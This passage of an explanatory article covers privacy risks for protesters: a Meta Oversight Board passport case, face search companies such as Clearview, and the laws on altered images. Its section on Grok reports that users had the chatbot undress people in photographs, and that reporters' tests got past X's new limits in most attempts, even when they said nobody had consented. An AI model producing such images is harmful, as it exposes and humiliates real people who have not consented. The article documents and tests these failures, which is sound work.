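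A majority of the Oversight Board agreed that the picture should stay up, according to *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting*. The man had arranged for reporters to record the protest, and the Russian authorities already had his details. The majority thought he was entitled to accept the risk.

The minority answered that agreeing to be photographed at a press event is different from agreeing to have your passport details stay on Facebook indefinitely. The protester had first intended to burn the passport, which would have destroyed the details. The minority also feared identity theft, and harassment by people acting for the Russian state. They thought the agency could have reported the protest without showing his details. This is a strong point, because covering the number would not have weakened the protest.

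The case still shows the danger of a strict rule. Without the exemption, Meta would have removed a news report to protect a man who wanted the publicity. Meta used the exemption only 44 times across all its rules in the year to June 2025. An unknown activist who posted a torn passport would not have had the extra review Meta gives major outlets, and Meta would probably have removed the post. A similar ban on names and faces would affect far more protest pictures.

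Strict wording doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either. Meta has no software dedicated to finding personal details and relies instead on programs that look for posts likely to spread widely or cause harm. These programs flagged the news agency's picture within hours, but they may miss an address that a few hostile users share.

The Board recommended letting adults post their own details as part of a protest, once Meta has the technology to recognise such posts. This exception would not have covered the passport picture, because the news agency posted it. Meta had warned that people could use a protest exception as a pretext for exposing others. Limiting it to the poster's own details would reduce that risk if Meta can tell whose details they are, but Meta told the Board that it has no automated system for doing so.

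### Limits on face search

Privacy rules usually take effect after someone has been exposed, whereas limits on face search could prevent some people from being identified at all. In November 2021 Facebook announced it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Earlier that year, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois who said the company had collected their face data without proper consent.

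Meta has since returned to face recognition for narrower purposes. In 2024 it began comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures. It also began testing video selfies to help users recover locked accounts, and neither use identifies strangers in a crowd.

Facebook shut down its own face recognition but left users' photographs online, where other companies could collect them. Facebook and Google had already demanded in 2020 that Clearview stop taking pictures from their sites. Clearview replied that it had a constitutional right to use public information, and its gallery has grown enormously since.

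Some face search companies let people opt out. PimEyes has accepted requests to hide a person's face from its results, and Clearview has accepted them from residents of some American states. Each opt-out applies to one company. People usually have to supply a photograph of themselves, and to block new pictures of them, the company has to keep some record of their face for comparison. An opt-out also doesn't help someone whose opponents have already identified them.

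In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to restrict its American sales largely to government bodies. The settlement protects demonstrators from private opponents who might have bought access, but not from the Department of Homeland Security. Private groups can still use other tools, as Betar did with NesherAI. Clearview doesn't offer its service in the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, although its gallery may still contain pictures of people who live there.

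### What X stopped Grok from doing

On 14 January 2026, a week after users had asked Grok to remove the Minneapolis agent's mask, X announced new limits on the chatbot's image editing. X was responding to a different scandal, in which people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. According to DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also limited image creation and editing through that account to paying subscribers.

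The limits often failed in independent tests soon afterwards. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that the European non-profit AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of people with Grok. In the tests for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and told it that the people shown had not consented. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in the first round of these tests, in mid-January.

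Reporters ran these tests within weeks of the announcement, and X may have improved the limits since. They also chose their own requests, so the failure rate for ordinary users could differ. But the limits gave little protection in the tests, failing in most attempts even when the user admitted that nobody had consented.

The limits concern revealing clothing, so they would not protect most demonstrators even if they worked perfectly. They do not cover adding tears to an arrested woman's face, changing the words on a placard, inventing the face behind a mask, or removing a hijab, which Grok did in the Guardian's tests. Restricting the tool to subscribers may discourage casual users, but it does not stop anyone willing to pay.

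### What the law reaches

Most laws in this area cover sexual images, the collection of face data or the publication of personal details. They usually do not apply to an altered picture of a clothed demonstrator.

| Law | Does it reach an altered, non-sexual picture of a protester? | Does it reach a government that posts one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on untargeted face scraping | No | No, though it applies to public bodies that build face databases this way |
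| EU AI Act, disclosure of deepfakes | Yes, if the picture looks authentic and the maker is not acting privately | Yes, for public bodies in the EU |
| US Take It Down Act | No | No |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | No | No |
| Doxxing statutes | Only if the post also exposes the person, and usually only with intent to harm | Rarely |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not mention searching an existing database. Data protection law fills part of this gap, and several European regulators have used it to fine Clearview.

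The Act's disclosure rule is the only one in the table that clearly covers a picture like the White House's version of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. A European ministry that used AI to add tears to a protester's face would have to disclose the change. It would not have to take the picture down, and each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. For obvious satire, a less intrusive notice is enough.

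The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law could help a demonstrator whose face someone has put on a naked body. It does not cover edits that aren't intimate, such as those that made Levy Armstrong appear to cry and the wrestlers appear to smile.

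Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue companies that don't. The law excludes photographs and does not apply to government bodies. A demonstrator might therefore be able to use this law to sue a company that turned their picture into a face embedding, but not a stranger who posted the picture.

Such suits can be expensive for companies, as Facebook found. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement in a suit against Clearview that gave people in its gallery a 23% stake in the company instead of a fixed cash payment, so their compensation depends on the company's success.

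Doxxing laws differ widely in whom they protect. A US federal statute makes it a crime to publish the home address or phone number of federal officers, jurors or witnesses in order to threaten them, but it does not protect demonstrators as such. Illinois lets victims of doxxing sue if the publisher meant to harm or harass them, with an exception for constitutionally protected speech. Germany made it a crime in 2021 to spread someone's personal data in a way that is likely and intended to expose them to certain crimes. Lawmakers were responding partly to lists of political enemies that extremists had circulated.

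Hong Kong passed a law against doxxing in 2021, two years after mass protests in which opponents exposed the personal details of both police officers and demonstrators. Critics feared that the authorities would use it to suppress criticism of the police. Neutral wording may not be enough to make such a law fair, because a government can prosecute people who expose its officers and ignore those who expose its opponents.

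An altered picture can also be defamatory if it conveys a false claim about someone, so a demonstrator may have a case against a private publisher. Suing the US government for defamation is much harder, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against it, excludes libel and slander. Levy Armstrong's lawyer has instead cited the White House's picture in her criminal case.
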